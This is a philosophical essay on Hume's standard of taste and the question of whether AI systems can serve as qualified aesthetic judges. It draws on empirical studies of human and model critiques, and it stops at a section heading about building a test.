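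Zangwill doubts that such questionnaires reveal how people really think. He compares the participants to beginners in moral philosophy who insist that no moral view is better than any other, and then condemn anyone who disagrees. *The Problem of Taste to the Experimental Test*, by Contesi, Terrone and colleagues, makes a similar criticism. Philosophers since Hume have known that people say there is no disputing about tastes, and are puzzled that the same people argue about films, defer to critics and dismiss some opinions as absurd. Contesi and colleagues point out that many people sincerely reject racism but still pass over job applicants with black-sounding names. Their stated beliefs don't show that their behaviour is free of racism, and a survey of stated beliefs about beauty likewise cannot show that people behave like relativists when they argue about it.

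This seems right, but behaviour does not clearly support realism either. Cova and colleagues suggest that people may argue about art to change one another's attitudes, as an expressivist would expect, and may praise someone's taste because it reveals an admirable character rather than because it detects beauty. Neither explanation requires a hidden belief that one side is correct. Anyone who thinks people do have this belief also has to explain why so many deny it when asked.

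The survey also left out the kind of case Hume thought decisive. Participants chose something they loved, perhaps a sunset or a favourite song, and imagined a stranger who did not care for it. Hume himself might have called many of these differences blameless. His argument depended on comparing works of very unequal merit, and the survey did not ask about someone who thought Ogilby was as good as Milton.

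In *De gustibus est disputandum*, Bonard, Cova and Humbert-Droz asked 241 Americans whether they had ever said or thought that one person had better taste than another, and 93 per cent said yes. This confirms that people rank tastes, but an expressivist can rank tastes too, and so can Hume on Gracyk's reading.

Of the 224 participants who defined good taste, a quarter said that people with good taste like the same things as the participants themselves. Slightly more, 25.9 per cent, said that such people can tell good art from bad or like things that have real quality. Another 14.7 per cent mentioned things that most people like or approve of, though only four participants mentioned anything like the test of time. Just three referred to experts.

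Hardly anyone, then, thinks of good taste as agreement with qualified critics. The ideal-critic formula could still be correct, because people can use a word correctly without knowing what makes their statements true. They talked about water for thousands of years before anyone knew it was made of hydrogen and oxygen. But defenders of the formula cannot present it as a summary of what people already have in mind.

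People may also be more willing to set aside their own preferences when they call a work bad than when they call it good. When Bonard and colleagues asked for definitions of bad taste, 29 per cent mentioned liking things with no aesthetic value, and only 20 per cent mentioned liking things they themselves disliked. This resembles the finding that wine judges were more consistent about wines they disliked. However, Cova and Pain had earlier found no such difference between "beautiful" and "ugly", so the pattern may not hold up.

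## Why should anyone care what ideal critics would approve?

Suppose a man enjoys detective novels, finds Milton dull, and accepts that ideal critics would prefer Milton. He has learned something about Milton and the critics, but the critics are quite unlike him, and it isn't obvious why their preferences should give him any reason to put down his detective novel. In a 2002 article, Levinson called this the "real problem" with Hume's standard of taste. It is separate from the charge of circularity, because it would remain even if the man had a complete and accurate list of true judges.

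### Levinson's answer

Levinson's answer appeals to each person's own interest in having good experiences. He begins with masterworks, which have passed Hume's test of time and so probably reward attention unusually well.

Levinson then uses the masterworks to identify the ideal critics. *Levinson on the Aesthetic Ideal* (Riggle, 2013) summarises his view that ideal critics are people whose sensibilities allow them to appreciate masterworks fully and for the right reasons. They get more out of Homer than a casual reader does, so when they also find a new or forgotten poem rewarding, we can expect it to have a good deal to offer. For Levinson, a work's value is its capacity to give such critics experiences worth having for their own sake.

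A man who is bored by Milton still wants the kind of enjoyment that ideal critics get from reading. The critics know from their own reading how much there is to enjoy in Milton, and he can't find this out while Milton bores him. He therefore has a reason to trust them and make an effort. John Stuart Mill similarly argued that, to compare two pleasures, we should ask people who have known both.

Hume supports this argument when he observes that many people have only a faint perception of beauty when left to themselves, but can relish a fine stroke once somebody points it out. He also thought that delicacy about wit and beauty is always desirable, because it is the source of the finest and most innocent enjoyments, whereas a very delicate palate can be a nuisance to the person who has it and to his friends. But his own account of comparison suggests that this is too cheerful, because people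 who know the best work find inferior work painful. A reader who learns to love Milton may no longer be able to bear the prose in his detective novels.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Levinson reads Hume as holding that a work's aesthetic value is only its capacity to give pleasure, and Shelley disputes this. If Shelley is right, the man might have a reason to admire Milton that doesn't depend on how much he would enjoy him. But that reason is unlikely to persuade someone who asks why he should care about anything in a poem besides enjoyment.

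### Could he share the critics' pleasures?

Levinson's argument is weakest where it moves from the critics' enjoyment to the man's. *A Psychological Interpretation of Hume’s Standard of Taste* (2010), an essay that develops Levinson's view, treats the standard as a way of predicting what a person could enjoy. The prediction works only if people have similar capacities. If we plotted how much different people could enjoy a certain symphony, we might get a narrow bell curve with the standard at its peak. If the curve were wider, the peak would predict any one listener's enjoyment less accurately. If there were two separate peaks, a single standard would be a poor guide for one group or the other.

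The same essay gives the example of women who have four types of colour receptor instead of three. They can distinguish more colours than other people, so a wall that looks evenly painted to most of us may look patchy to them. They see more accurately, but that gives the rest of us no reason to choose the paint they prefer. Likewise, the critics' ability to notice finer differences matters to the man only if he could come to enjoy what they enjoy.

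Suppose he enjoys detective novels at 6 out of 10. With practice he would enjoy Milton at 8 if his capacities are like the critics', but only at 3 if they are not. Milton is the better choice only if the chance that he resembles the critics is above 60 per cent. If the effort of learning to read Milton takes away one point, the chance has to be above 80 per cent. So the reason Levinson offers is stronger for some people than for others. A student who already likes difficult poetry and has fifty years of reading ahead of her should probably listen to the critics, but a man of seventy who has tried *Paradise Lost* three times probably doesn't need to.

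The Bordeaux ratings described earlier offer Levinson mild support, though they also suggest that a like-minded friend may be a better guide than any critic. They don't test his claim directly, because it is about what people could learn to enjoy and the ratings record what they already enjoy. A better test would be to train some people and ask whether they were glad of it. Even that would be hard to interpret, because people who have spent two years learning to appreciate something don't like to think they wasted their time.

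Jeffrey Wieand thinks that people can't change their taste very much, and that they fall into groups that find it very hard to enjoy one another's art. On his view, true judges are useful because they tell us what sort of people we are, and our taste is good to the extent that we agree with them. *A Psychological Interpretation of Hume’s Standard of Taste* compares caring about how good our taste is to caring about an IQ score that we can do little to raise. People do care about IQ, but mostly because they think intelligence is useful for other things. It is harder to say what else good taste is useful for, except perhaps deciding who should judge a poetry prize.

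Railton gives critics a more modest authority. On his account, they matter because they are good at detecting what suits widely shared capacities for enjoyment. A critic is rather like a piano tuner, who hears that one string is slightly flat when the audience notices only that the slow movement sounds sour. The audience has reason to trust the tuner, without becoming tuners or even admiring them, because what she detects affects their own enjoyment.

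Railton also relies on shared capacities, but he makes them part of what merit is. Suppose that only a few specialists could ever enjoy a certain poem. If we measure value by the rewards that ideal critics receive, the poem may be a masterpiece that most people have no reason to care about. Railton instead measures value by how well a work suits people in general, which gives the poem a much weaker claim to be a masterpiece. His account therefore leaves a smaller gap between what is good and what an ordinary reader has a reason to read, though it doesn't close the gap for someone whose capacities are unusual.

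### Oliver meets an ideal critic

Levinson's answer encourages people to become more like ideal critics, and some philosophers doubt that this is a good idea. In *On the Aesthetic Ideal*, Riggle (2015) imagines Oliver, who loves Proust, Radiohead and the painter Giorgio Morandi, is fairly indifferent to Mozart and Monet, and dislikes Celine Dion. Oliver meets Oscar, an ideal critic, who tells him that perfecting his sensibility will give him access to all the aesthetic value in the world. Oliver is tempted, but afraid of losing something.

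Someone might not want to perfect his taste because he is afraid of becoming just like everybody else. If everyone perfected their taste, they would all admire the same things, which the philosopher Alexander Nehamas calls "a nightmare". Levinson offered several replies. Ideal critics would have reached perfection by different routes, they could have different favourites among works of equal merit, and their memories would affect how they experienced the works they all admired. Riggle finds these replies weak. Levinson defines a person's aesthetic personality as a set of preferences, so two critics with the same preferences have the same personality, even if their histories and experiences differ.

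But Riggle also doubts that uniformity is such a nightmare. For all he knows, every city has someone with nearly his taste, and this doesn't bother him. A world where people only pretended to love the same things would be bad, but it is harder to see what is wrong with one where everyone sincerely did. It also wouldn't make sense to choose Brahms over Schubert just because someone else with your taste had chosen Schubert. This seems right about individuals, but a world with one taste might still be worse than ours, because artists who didn't suit that taste would have no audience and might stop making things. Hume's standard would not lead to such a world, though, if the joint verdict includes blameless differences, as *The Chief Business of the True Judges in Hume’s Standard of Taste* proposes.

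Riggle thinks Oliver's real fear is for the works he loves. They are part of his life, and he returns to them as he would to close friends. It wouldn't comfort him to learn that thousands of others love them too, or that he will love other things instead. Such love also makes people less interested in looking elsewhere. The American painter Charles Burchfield wrote in his journal that the nature around his home was all the beauty he wished for, and that he did not envy the Italians their skies. Proust's young narrator weeps when he says goodbye to the hawthorns near his family's country house and promises to visit them every spring, though he soon breaks the promise. An ideal critic would have to treat such devotion as a distraction from everything else worth seeing.

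Riggle doubts that Oscar could love things in this way and still be an ideal critic. He can't imagine one person loving everything that deserves it, from Proust and Hemingway to ball gowns and death metal. Oscar might instead imagine what it is like to love each of them, but people's own attachments seem to limit what they can imagine loving. Or he might put his attachments aside and judge impartially, as we expect a good moral judge to do. Riggle considers this the most promising reply, but suspects that someone who puts aside his own character also loses something essential to appreciation.

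Riggle discusses an apparent counterexample, the guitarist Marty Friedman, who left the heavy metal band Megadeth and became a star of Japanese pop. Riggle says Friedman lost interest in metal, and so did not love both at once. But plenty of people seem to love both Bach and punk. Riggle admits that his objections aren't conclusive, and only suggests that a style of one's own may be a better ideal than a critic's sensibility.

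Kieran (2008), in *Why Ideal Critics are Not Ideal*, raises a different problem. Kieran argues that I am unlikely to be able to know how I would respond to a work if I were ideally qualified, so I would struggle to use that response to find out what I have reason to enjoy. My character and past affect how I appreciate a work, and refining my taste would change my character in ways I can't foresee. Supposing that my ideal counterpart has superhuman abilities solves only part of the problem, according to Kieran, and undermines a central reason for appealing to idealised critics.

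I can avoid Kieran's problem by asking real critics, who have already been through the training, instead of guessing about an imaginary version of myself. But then Levinson's problem returns. My ideal counterpart's pleasures would matter to me because I could come to feel them. A real critic is someone else, so I would have to know that we were alike before her training began, and critics' reviews rarely give much evidence about that.

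A defender of Hume can grant a good deal of this, because a standard for correct verdicts doesn't have to be a model for living. Oliver can accept that Mozart's music is better than he finds it and still spend the evening listening to Radiohead. Similarly, a dictionary settles how to spell a word, but writers don't have to love every word in it. Riggle agrees that his argument doesn't affect Hume's standard. Hume never claimed that everyone should try to become a true judge.

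This reply weakens Levinson's answer to the real problem, which relied on the benefits of becoming more like the critics. If Oliver need not follow them, their verdict on Mozart may be correct and still give him little reason to do anything.

### Whose taste counts as qualified?

Another reason for ignoring the critics is that their qualifications may only be marks of social privilege. The sociologist Pierre Bourdieu argued in *Distinction* that people's taste reflects their upbringing. Kátai (2024) sets Bourdieu's account against Hume's in *Can Critics Create a Standard of Taste?*. Families and schools pass on knowledge and preferences, which Bourdieu calls cultural capital, and habits of responding, which he calls habitus. People then use taste to recognise their own class and keep others out. On this view, critics have no better access to beauty than anyone else, and when they announce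 a standard they impose the dominant group's preferences on everybody.

The literary theorist Barbara Herrnstein Smith made a similar charge about the test of time. She argued that people with cultural power mostly belong to the established classes or serve them, so the texts that survive will tend to support the established order. Zahrádka (2014), in *Does “Great” Art Exist?*, replies that many canonical works did the opposite. Manet's *Olympia*, Goya's *Los Caprichos* and Nabokov's *Lolita* all offended the morals or conventions of their time. He also cites Willie van Peer's comparison of *Romeo and Juliet* with its main source, a moralising poem by Arthur Brooke that urged people to obey the social order. If ideology decided which works survive, Brooke's poem should have done better than Shakespeare's play.

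These examples refute the claim that only conformist works survive, but Herrnstein Smith described a tendency, which a few exceptions can't refute. Van Peer's explanation is that Brooke's poem had inferior literary qualities, but that judgment relies on the standard the sceptic is questioning. Zahrádka also argues that few canonical works are by women because women mostly lacked access to literary education before 1800, not because people rejected what women wrote. This may be largely true, but it only moves the injustice to an earlier stage, and the canon still reflects the interests of those who could get an education.

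Zahrádka thinks a different argument of Herrnstein Smith's is more damaging. Herrnstein Smith reports that almost every one of Shakespeare's sonnets has at some time given her the most intense literary experience she is capable of, and at another has struck her as clumsy, silly or bland. She concludes that a verdict depends on the reader's needs, interests and expectations at the time, which she calls a personal economy. Hume would blame some of this on mood and ask her to reread the sonnets when calm. That is reasonable if her opinions settle with rereading. If they keep changing all her life, someone has to decide which reading counts, and Hume's five qualities don't help, since she has the same education and good sense every time.

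The philosopher Carolyn Korsmeyer concludes that women could not have become true judges in Hume's day, according to a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, because society excluded them from public affairs and expected a modesty that ruled out the necessary breadth of experience. The reviewer, Stephanie Ross, replies that this was a fault of the period and not of the theory, and that today we can name eminent female critics in all the arts. Ross is right that nothing in the five qualities excludes women. But the test of time relies on the admiration of earlier generations, and in most of those generations men's admiration decided which works survived.

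Hume's remarks are good evidence for the social objection. In his example of the coarse painting, the person who admires it for lack of comparison is "a peasant or Indian". His stated point is about opportunity, and he doesn't say that peasants are incapable of learning. But he assumes that an Indian has nothing worth comparing the painting with, as if only European art could train the eye. He doesn't consider that someone who had spent a lifetime among his own people's carvings or textiles might be a better judge of them than Hume was.

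Hume's passage on the Quran is worse. He calls the book a "wild and absurd performance", and argues that its praise of justice and charity deserves no credit, because words like "justice" and "charity" express approval in any language. He says its stories praise treachery, cruelty and revenge whenever these benefit believers. But he only supposes what the Arabic words must mean, which suggests he could not read them. He also gives no sign of having practised on Arabic literature or compared the book with anything else in its tradition.

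Hume refuses to bend his moral standard for any writer, which one might offer in his defence. He is severe on Christians too, and complains that religious bigotry disfigures two French tragedies, *Polyeucte* and *Athalie*. But he still calls those plays "very fine", while he finds nothing to admire in the Quran. Also, "absurd" is not a moral criticism, and Hume himself says that a critic of ancient poetry must overlook the absurdities of pagan theology.

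Hume was therefore not a qualified judge of the Quran by his own rules about practice, comparison and prejudice. We can criticise his verdict without giving up his standard, because freedom from prejudice is part of that standard. This is the best reply to the social objection. If Bourdieu were right that no taste is better than any other, it would be hard to say what was wrong with Hume's opinion, except that it belonged to his class and period.

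The reply works only if someone notices the prejudice. A panel of eighteenth-century Scottish gentlemen could have sincerely tried to judge as "man in general" and still agreed about the Quran, because each would have mistaken his own point of view for a general one. Whoever chooses the judges therefore needs some who grew up with the works and some who did not, and should be suspicious when only one group admires or despises a work.

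### What an author wants to know

An author who asks for an opinion wants other people to enjoy what he has written. Unlike the man with the detective novel, he already has a reason to care what some of them think, and only has to decide which people.

Someone who has written a poem should sometimes want the experts' verdict. He may be about to send it to a magazine whose editors read hundreds of poems a month, or be wondering whether to give up his job to write. He may also just want to improve. Experts who resemble Railton's critics are especially useful for this, because they can show him that the third stanza repeats the second, while an ordinary reader may know only that she lost interest halfway through.

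At other times expert opinion hardly matters. Someone who has written verses for his sister's wedding wants to know whether the guests will laugh and whether his sister will be touched. A children's author wants to know what six-year-olds will make of her story. Both need predictions, and the best way to check those is usually to try the work on a few members of its intended audience. An expert who relied on her own taste instead could easily mislead the author, as the split between MFA-trained and general readers over imitations of famous writers suggests.

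Hume's rules about audience and purpose bring the two questions closer together. A true judge who followed them would not condemn the wedding verses for being unlike Milton, though verses that delight everyone at the wedding may still be a weak poem. MacLachlan takes the rule about audiences to imply that there are many tastes, one for each time and place. Ross thinks that goes too far, because a verdict carries weight only if the person giving it has enough experience of works of that kind. The guests can tell the poet whether they enjoyed his verses, but someone who has heard many wedding speeches can better judge whether they were good of their kind.

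An author may also hear the experts' verdict and decide not to act on it. Suppose he loves long, winding sentences and the experts think he uses too many. They may be right, and it is useful for him to know how much these sentences will put off readers like them. But if he writes that way because it expresses something he cares about, he has the same kind of reason to keep his sentences as Oliver has to keep Radiohead.

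An evaluator should answer the question the author is asking. If she can't tell which question that is, she can answer both separately, for example by saying that the guests will love the poem, but that several of the rhymes are forced and a magazine would probably reject it. She shouldn't combine the answers into one score, because the poet can't tell from a 7 that the guests would give the poem a 9 and the editors a 5. She should also be careful with the word "excellent", because he may think she means the poem is ready to publish when she means his sister will be delighted. If he asks only whether a poem is good, she can begin by asking who it is for.

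## Could an AI system be a true judge?

A poet who asks an AI system whether his poem is good may want its verdict to count alongside those of other good judges and help form the joint verdict. Or he may want it only to estimate what good judges would say.

An AI system that predicts the verdicts of true judges is not thereby a true judge, just as an exit poll that forecasts an election perfectly does not cast a vote. A poll that disagrees with the count is wrong, but a voter who disagrees with the rest has made no mistake, and in a close race she may change who wins. Similarly, if six true judges admire a sonnet and a seventh does not, the three-way rule leaves its merit unsettled. A system that predicts all seven will dislike the sonnet is mistaken about the judges.

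An AI system could predict the verdicts of Hume's true judges without having any of the five qualities he requires of them, just as a bookmaker who never reads novels can set accurate odds on a literary prize by listening to gossip. To be one of the judges, the system would need all five qualities and, on Hume's theory, would also have to feel something in response to the work.

### A critic that may feel nothing

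For Hume, a critic's verdict rests on the pleasure or displeasure that a work causes, and the critics' joint verdict is a shared feeling. A system that feels neither would have nothing to contribute to that joint verdict, however well it wrote about poems. Suppose developers train such a system on the ratings of seven critics and then add it to the panel as an eighth. If it only reproduces the pattern in their ratings, its vote just counts their judgments a second time.

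*The Algorithmic Eye*, an essay on language models and Hume, replies that what matters about Hume's critic is how well his feelings match those of other people. A model learns from what people have quoted, praised and canonised, so its verdicts may be a "statistical echo" of their agreement. This is a good reason to trust a model to predict people's verdicts, but not to count it as one of the judges, because an echo adds no independent judgment.

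Developers often adjust a model according to people's ratings of its answers, which *Artificial Aesthetics* (2026) describes as pooling the judgments of many "true judges". But Hume thought true judges were rare, and thousands of raters will mostly be ordinary readers unless someone selects them carefully. Clicks and shares are an even worse guide. *How to Build a Benchmark That Actually Measures Taste* (2026) warns that training on them risks mistaking outrage and popularity for craft.

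A better argument for letting an AI system join the panel draws on the *Treatise*, where Hume classed the sense of beauty among the calm passions and wrote that some of these are "more known by their effects than by the immediate feeling or sensation". Perhaps approving of a poem consists largely in effects such as returning to it, choosing it over other poems, and defending its odd lines. If so, a system that reliably did these things because of the poem's own features might approve of the poem, whether or not the system was conscious. But Hume thought people do feel calm passions, however faintly. Also, few people would conclude that a chess program likes the strong openings it reliably chooses.

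Nobody knows whether any AI system feels anything. A model's statement that a poem moved it is poor evidence of feeling, because the model learned from people who write such sentences. A denial is also poor evidence, since developers can train a model to deny having feelings. Arielli (2024), in *Made by and for humans?*, draws on the philosopher Maurice Merleau-Ponty to suggest that a system may need a body, and perhaps drives of its own, to share human taste. This is more plausible for dance than for sonnets, although readers feel a poem's rhythm partly in their breath.

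Feeling matters much less for a predictor. A doctor can predict which injections will hurt without having had them. *Interoceptive Divergence in Aesthetic Evaluation and Implications for Human-AI Alignment* (2026) compared how people and AI linked beauty to emotions across 347 images. The links were similar for joy and disgust but differed for awe, surprise and craving. People tended to separate what they craved from what they found beautiful. The AI may not have done so in its ratings, and a predictor that confuses the two will make mistakes about people. The comparison is rough because it used 500 people but only five runs of the AI. It is also weak evidence about whether AI feels, because a system could match people's answers about awe without feeling any.

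A predictor without feelings may also do worse with original work. People often guess whether a joke will amuse others by noticing whether they laugh themselves. A system that cannot do this has to extrapolate from how people reacted to earlier works, which should be easier for another competent sonnet than for a poem unlike anything before it. Arielli warns that relying on average preferences can produce "artificial kitsch", because interesting art often goes against them.

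People who try to decide whether a system appreciates a poem usually have only the system's prose to go on, so they are making something like an aesthetic judgment themselves. *Artificial Intelligence and Aesthetic Judgment* (Hullman, Holtzman and Gelman, 2023) made this point early about AI output in general. It discusses Douglas Hofstadter, who dismissed a chatbot's imitation of him explaining why he wrote *Gödel, Escher, Bach* as vague and inauthentic. Hofstadter was well placed to know that the chatbot had his reasons wrong. But Hullman and colleagues warn that examining AI output becomes pointless if we assume in advance that it lacks whatever we are looking for. Fluent criticism can just as easily win us over, so tests of particular abilities are a better guide than the general impression a critique makes.

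### Does the critic notice what is there?

A delicate critic notices slight qualities and names only those that are present. A taster who listed the same forty flavours for every cask would mention leather and iron whenever they were there, but this wouldn't show a fine palate, because he would also mention them when they were not.

Some AI critics resemble this taster. *Can MLLMs Critique Like Humans?* (Ghiasvand, Amirizaniani and colleagues, 2026) used 1,227 photographs from r/photocritique, a Reddit forum where photographers criticise one another's work. It compared three human critiques of each photograph with critiques by nine multimodal models, which process images as well as text. The human critics were selective, mentioning composition in 48 per cent of their critiques and mood in about 11 per cent. Every model mentioned composition in more than 97 per cent of its critiques, and OpenAI's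 GPT-5.5 mentioned mood in 64 per cent.

The models also wrote two to three times as much as the humans, but length does not explain the whole difference. When Ghiasvand and colleagues asked seven of the models for only 30 to 60 words, close to the human average of 54, all seven still mentioned composition more than 91 per cent of the time. The real difference is probably somewhat smaller than measured, because the keyword search missed more topics in the shorter, less technical human critiques.

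Ghiasvand and colleagues tested how much the models relied on the photographs by keeping each photographer's title and description but removing the picture or replacing it with someone else's. They then measured how closely the models' critiques matched the human ones in topic, on a scale where identical texts score 1. GPT-5.5 scored 0.65 with the right photograph, 0.58 with none and 0.54 with the wrong one. Most of the resemblance therefore came from the title, the description and a general habit of writing about photographs. The models usually wrote a critique even when they received no photograph. Kimi K2.6, another of the strongest models, declined in 11 per cent of these cases, while every other model declined in about 1 per cent or fewer.

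These results do not show that AI systems lack delicacy. The measure is coarse, and it gives no credit to a critic who notices a flaw that everyone else missed. The photograph also helped GPT-5.5 and Kimi more than it helped the smaller models, one of which scored slightly higher without it. Companies have since released stronger models, which may rely more on the photograph.

Four AI judges also compared the critiques for usefulness, and chose GPT-5.5's over a human one in 85 to 99 per cent of pairs. The lead shrank but did not disappear when the models had to be brief. No people took part in this comparison, so it is unclear which critique a good photographer would prefer.

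### Reading about art and looking at it

Language models have processed far more poems than anyone could read in a lifetime. This looks like real practice, because someone who has the words of a poem has the poem itself. But a text-only system has processed only descriptions of paintings and films.

The philosopher Richard Wollheim held that judgments of aesthetic value must rest on first-hand experience of the object, which he called the acquaintance principle. Sauchelli (2023), in *In Defence of the Acquaintance Principle in Aesthetics*, defends versions of the principle that allow substitutes, such as a good photograph of a painting. A substitute has to present enough of the same aesthetic features, and the experience has to be of the right kind, since someone who taps on a painting while blindfolded touches it but learns nothing about how it looks. Sauchelli also thinks one work can acquaint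 us with a property of another, as when seeing how Titian balances the figures in *Diana and Actaeon* gives us a reasonable sense of the balance in *Diana and Callisto*.

An image file could therefore be an adequate substitute for a painting, but a review could not. Even thousands of reviews would not fully replace the painting, because critics cannot put everything they notice into words. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026) quotes the cognitive scientist Margaret Boden, who thought our aesthetic values are hard to recognise and even harder to state clearly. A further question is whether processing an image file counts as experiencing the picture. Giving the system more pictures would not satisfy anyone who thinks experience must be conscious.

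A system's practice also depends on how people responded to the works it learned from. Hume wanted critics to return to a work because florid beauty soon grows dull. Arielli describes a Google system that learned from more than 255,000 images, rated by amateur photographers, to predict a picture's appeal. If raters look at each picture only once, a system trained on their ratings will learn to predict first impressions.

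AI systems also have more practice with some traditions than with others. Yu, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Cultural Expert-Level Art Critique Evaluation with Vision-Language Models*, asked 15 models to critique 294 works of Chinese, Western, Japanese, Korean, Islamic and Indian art. Another AI system, Claude Opus 4.5, compared each critique with an expert's and scored it from 1 to 5. The models differed least in how well they wrote and most in how deeply they interpreted the works. One model offered generic praise for a farewell scene by the Ming dynasty painter Shen Zhou, while the expert identified particular brush techniques and the historical conventions behind the picture.

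Thirteen of the 15 models wrote higher-scoring critiques of Western art than of Chinese art. The average gap was 0.39 points, and it was larger when Yu and colleagues compared only landscapes, so a difference in genre did not cause it. The gap was more than a point for GPT-4o mini, while GPT-5.2 did very slightly better on Chinese art.

These scores measure how well the models criticised the works, not how much they liked them. They also depend heavily on one AI judge. When Yu and colleagues tried pairing Claude Opus 4.5 with GPT-5, the two judges disagreed badly. Human experts also struggled to agree, with a weighted kappa of 0.54 for matters such as coverage and writing quality, but only 0.35 for accuracy, depth and grasp of the culture.

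### Reputation and family resemblance

A critic free from prejudice judges the work and ignores its author's name and reputation. Jee and Shaw (2026), in *Critical Acclaim Orientation in Large Language Models*, tested how models choose when they have little besides a work's reputation to judge by. They gave eight models the titles and years of two films at a time and asked which film they preferred. Of the 200 films, 80 had critical acclaim but little commercial success, 80 had commercial success but no critical acclaim, and 40 had both.

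All eight models preferred films with only acclaim to films with only commercial success, choosing them in 66 per cent (Claude Haiku 4.5) to 88 per cent (GPT-5.4) of direct comparisons. For each of the four companies, the larger of its two models favoured acclaim more strongly. The smaller GPT-5.4 Nano, for example, chose the acclaimed film only 70 per cent of the time.

Fame alone does not explain the models' choices, since the purely commercial films typically had about twelve times as many votes on the film website IMDb as those with only acclaim. The films with only acclaim had higher audience ratings, but when Jee and Shaw adjusted for era, number of votes and audience rating, the gap between the two groups shrank only from about 0.97 to 0.70 standard deviations. Critical reputation therefore seems to influence the models' choices even after accounting for ordinary viewers' opinions.

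Critics may have been right about the films, so this is not necessarily prejudice. To detect prejudice, we would have to show a model the same film under different names, which Jee and Shaw did not do. When they asked four of the models which film to recommend to a general audience, the rankings changed a great deal. The models can therefore distinguish what critics admire from what a wide audience might enjoy, which is useful to an author who wants to know only one of the two.

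Another possible prejudice is a preference for one's own work. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) found that all the multimodal models it tested tended to favour their own outputs. The bias was relatively strong in Gemini 2.5 Pro and weak in GPT-4o. Models in the Qwen family also often favoured one another's outputs. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) found that labelling a text as a model's own or as another's can bias the model's judgment in either direction.

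However, a later study, *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026), found no detectable extra preference for a model's own writing. It attributed the apparent favouritism to a taste for AI-written text that models share. The photography experiment also shows why self-preference is hard to measure. GPT-5.5 chose its own critiques over human ones in 99 per cent of pairs, but Gemini 3.1 Pro chose GPT-5.5's critiques in 97 per cent, so the first figure is weak evidence of self-preference. GPT-4o preferred two small models' critiques to human ones in 73 to 81 per cent of pairs, while Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 5 did so in only 9 to 12 per cent. Ghiasvand and colleagues note that developers train many such models on GPT-4o's outputs, so it may have been responding to a style like its own.

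Hume thought we choose favourite authors who resemble us, and he did not blame anyone for it. On a panel of people with different temperaments, these preferences partly cancel out. If most AI systems like the same style, adding more of them to a panel won't offset that preference, even if they come from different companies. Removing the authors' names won't help either, because the style remains in the text.

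### Does the critic understand what the work is for?

Good sense requires a critic to see what a work is meant to do and whether its parts serve that purpose. In the photography study, smaller models often went through a fixed list of topics instead of answering the photographer's question, and excused likely flaws as deliberate choices. The strongest models showed better sense by answering the question and identifying the flaw, though they still covered too much.

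Writing like someone who understands a work is easier than understanding it. In *Assessing LLMs in Art Contexts*, Arita, Suzuki and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o a detailed procedure for writing criticism, based on the philosopher Noël Carroll's view that critics should judge how far a work achieves its aims. At a science festival, 60 visitors then tried to tell its critiques of five paintings from human ones. They were right 51.4 per cent of the time, close to chance.

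But Arita and colleagues had removed some of the usual clues to authorship. They checked GPT-4o's critiques for obvious factual errors, generated new critiques where necessary, and had an AI system rewrite most of the experts' critiques in a standard format. One human critique was a joke often attributed to Théophile Gautier, that Goya's portrait of the Spanish royal family looks like a grocer who has just won the lottery. Most visitors thought a machine had written it. The experiment shows that guided AI criticism can pass for an expert's.

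Arita and colleagues also gave 41 models short puzzles about artists' and critics' intentions. In one, an artist paints a picture to unsettle people. A critic finds it merely pleasant and praises it, and a second critic, who was unsettled, attacks the review. The model has to say what an onlooker would think the second critic believes the artist would feel on hearing this. Results varied widely between models, especially when the puzzles involved emotion or ambiguity. But the puzzles are a weak test of sense, because the model is told the artist's intention, which a critic usually has to work out from the painting. Arita and colleagues also acknowledge that such questions may not have a single correct answer.

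### Good taste or deference?

The models in Jee and Shaw's study ranked *Pather Panchali* near the top and *Cars 2* near the bottom. Most film critics would agree, but the models may only have been repeating what critics had written.

Philosophers who study aesthetic testimony debate whether we can properly form an aesthetic judgment on someone else's word. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Aesthetic Testimony* (2024) calls those who think we cannot pessimists, and those who think we sometimes can optimists. Kant was an early pessimist. He wrote that a hundred voices praising a poem will not make a man who dislikes it agree in his heart. More recently, Alison Hills has imagined Evelyn, who hears from the editor of the film magazine *Sight and Sound* that *Citizen Kane* is a great film. Hills thinks it would be odd for Evelyn to form a confident opinion just by taking his word for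 it. It also sounds odd to call Picasso's *Guernica* harrowing if you have never seen it, and odder still if you admit that you haven't.

Optimists about aesthetic testimony point out that people rely on it for lost works and natural beauty, and will spend time and money on a film because a critic praised it. Part of the dispute depends on what counts as a judgment. Nobody can appreciate a film just by hearing that it is good, but it is much less obvious that they can't come to believe, or even know, that it is good that way. A model that knows only films' reputations could therefore be right that *Pather Panchali* is the better of two films without having appreciated it.

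Some pessimists accept that testimony can give us knowledge but think we should not settle for it. C. Thi Nguyen argues that the point of engaging with art is the activity of judging, more than getting the judgment right, and compares deferring to others to taking a taxi to the finish line of a marathon. This is a good reason for a person to watch *Citizen Kane* before forming an opinion. It is less clearly a reason for an AI system, which may have nothing to gain from the activity and might as well defer if its job is to predict.

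Even a model that only predicts judgments needs good sources. Aaron Meskin argues that aesthetic testimony is often unreliable because people are snobbish or lack the education to judge. A model that learned its preferences from snobs might predict the verdicts of true judges badly, even though it would predict those of snobs very well.

Deference does more damage on a panel. A majority of the seven careless judges described earlier would nearly always be right, because their mistakes are independent. If six of them copied the seventh, the panel would always be unanimous but would be right only 82 per cent of the time, no more often than a single judge. Seven copies of one model could have the same problem, and so could different models trained on the same reviews.

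An organiser therefore has good reason, for now, to use AI systems as predictors and leave them out of the joint verdict. It is unclear whether they have the feelings that Hume's theory requires, and she cannot easily tell whether their opinions are independent of those of the critics already on her panel. Better performance on the five qualities could remove the doubt about independence, for instance if a system defended an unfashionable poem with reasons that the other judges came to accept, but it would not remove the doubt about feelings.

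The poet can get around both doubts if the AI system gives reasons he can check. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy limits the debate to pure testimony, in which the speaker gives a verdict without reasons. The poet has to trust the system if it tells him only that his poem is weak, but if it tells him that the third stanza repeats the second, he can reread both and see whether the repetition bothers him.

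## How could an AI evaluator be tested against qualified judges?

If an AI system gives the poet a verdict without reasons, he would benefit from knowing how often its earlier verdicts matched those of qualified judges. An organiser who asks the system to predict what good judges would say about a thousand entries needs to know this too.

### Building the test

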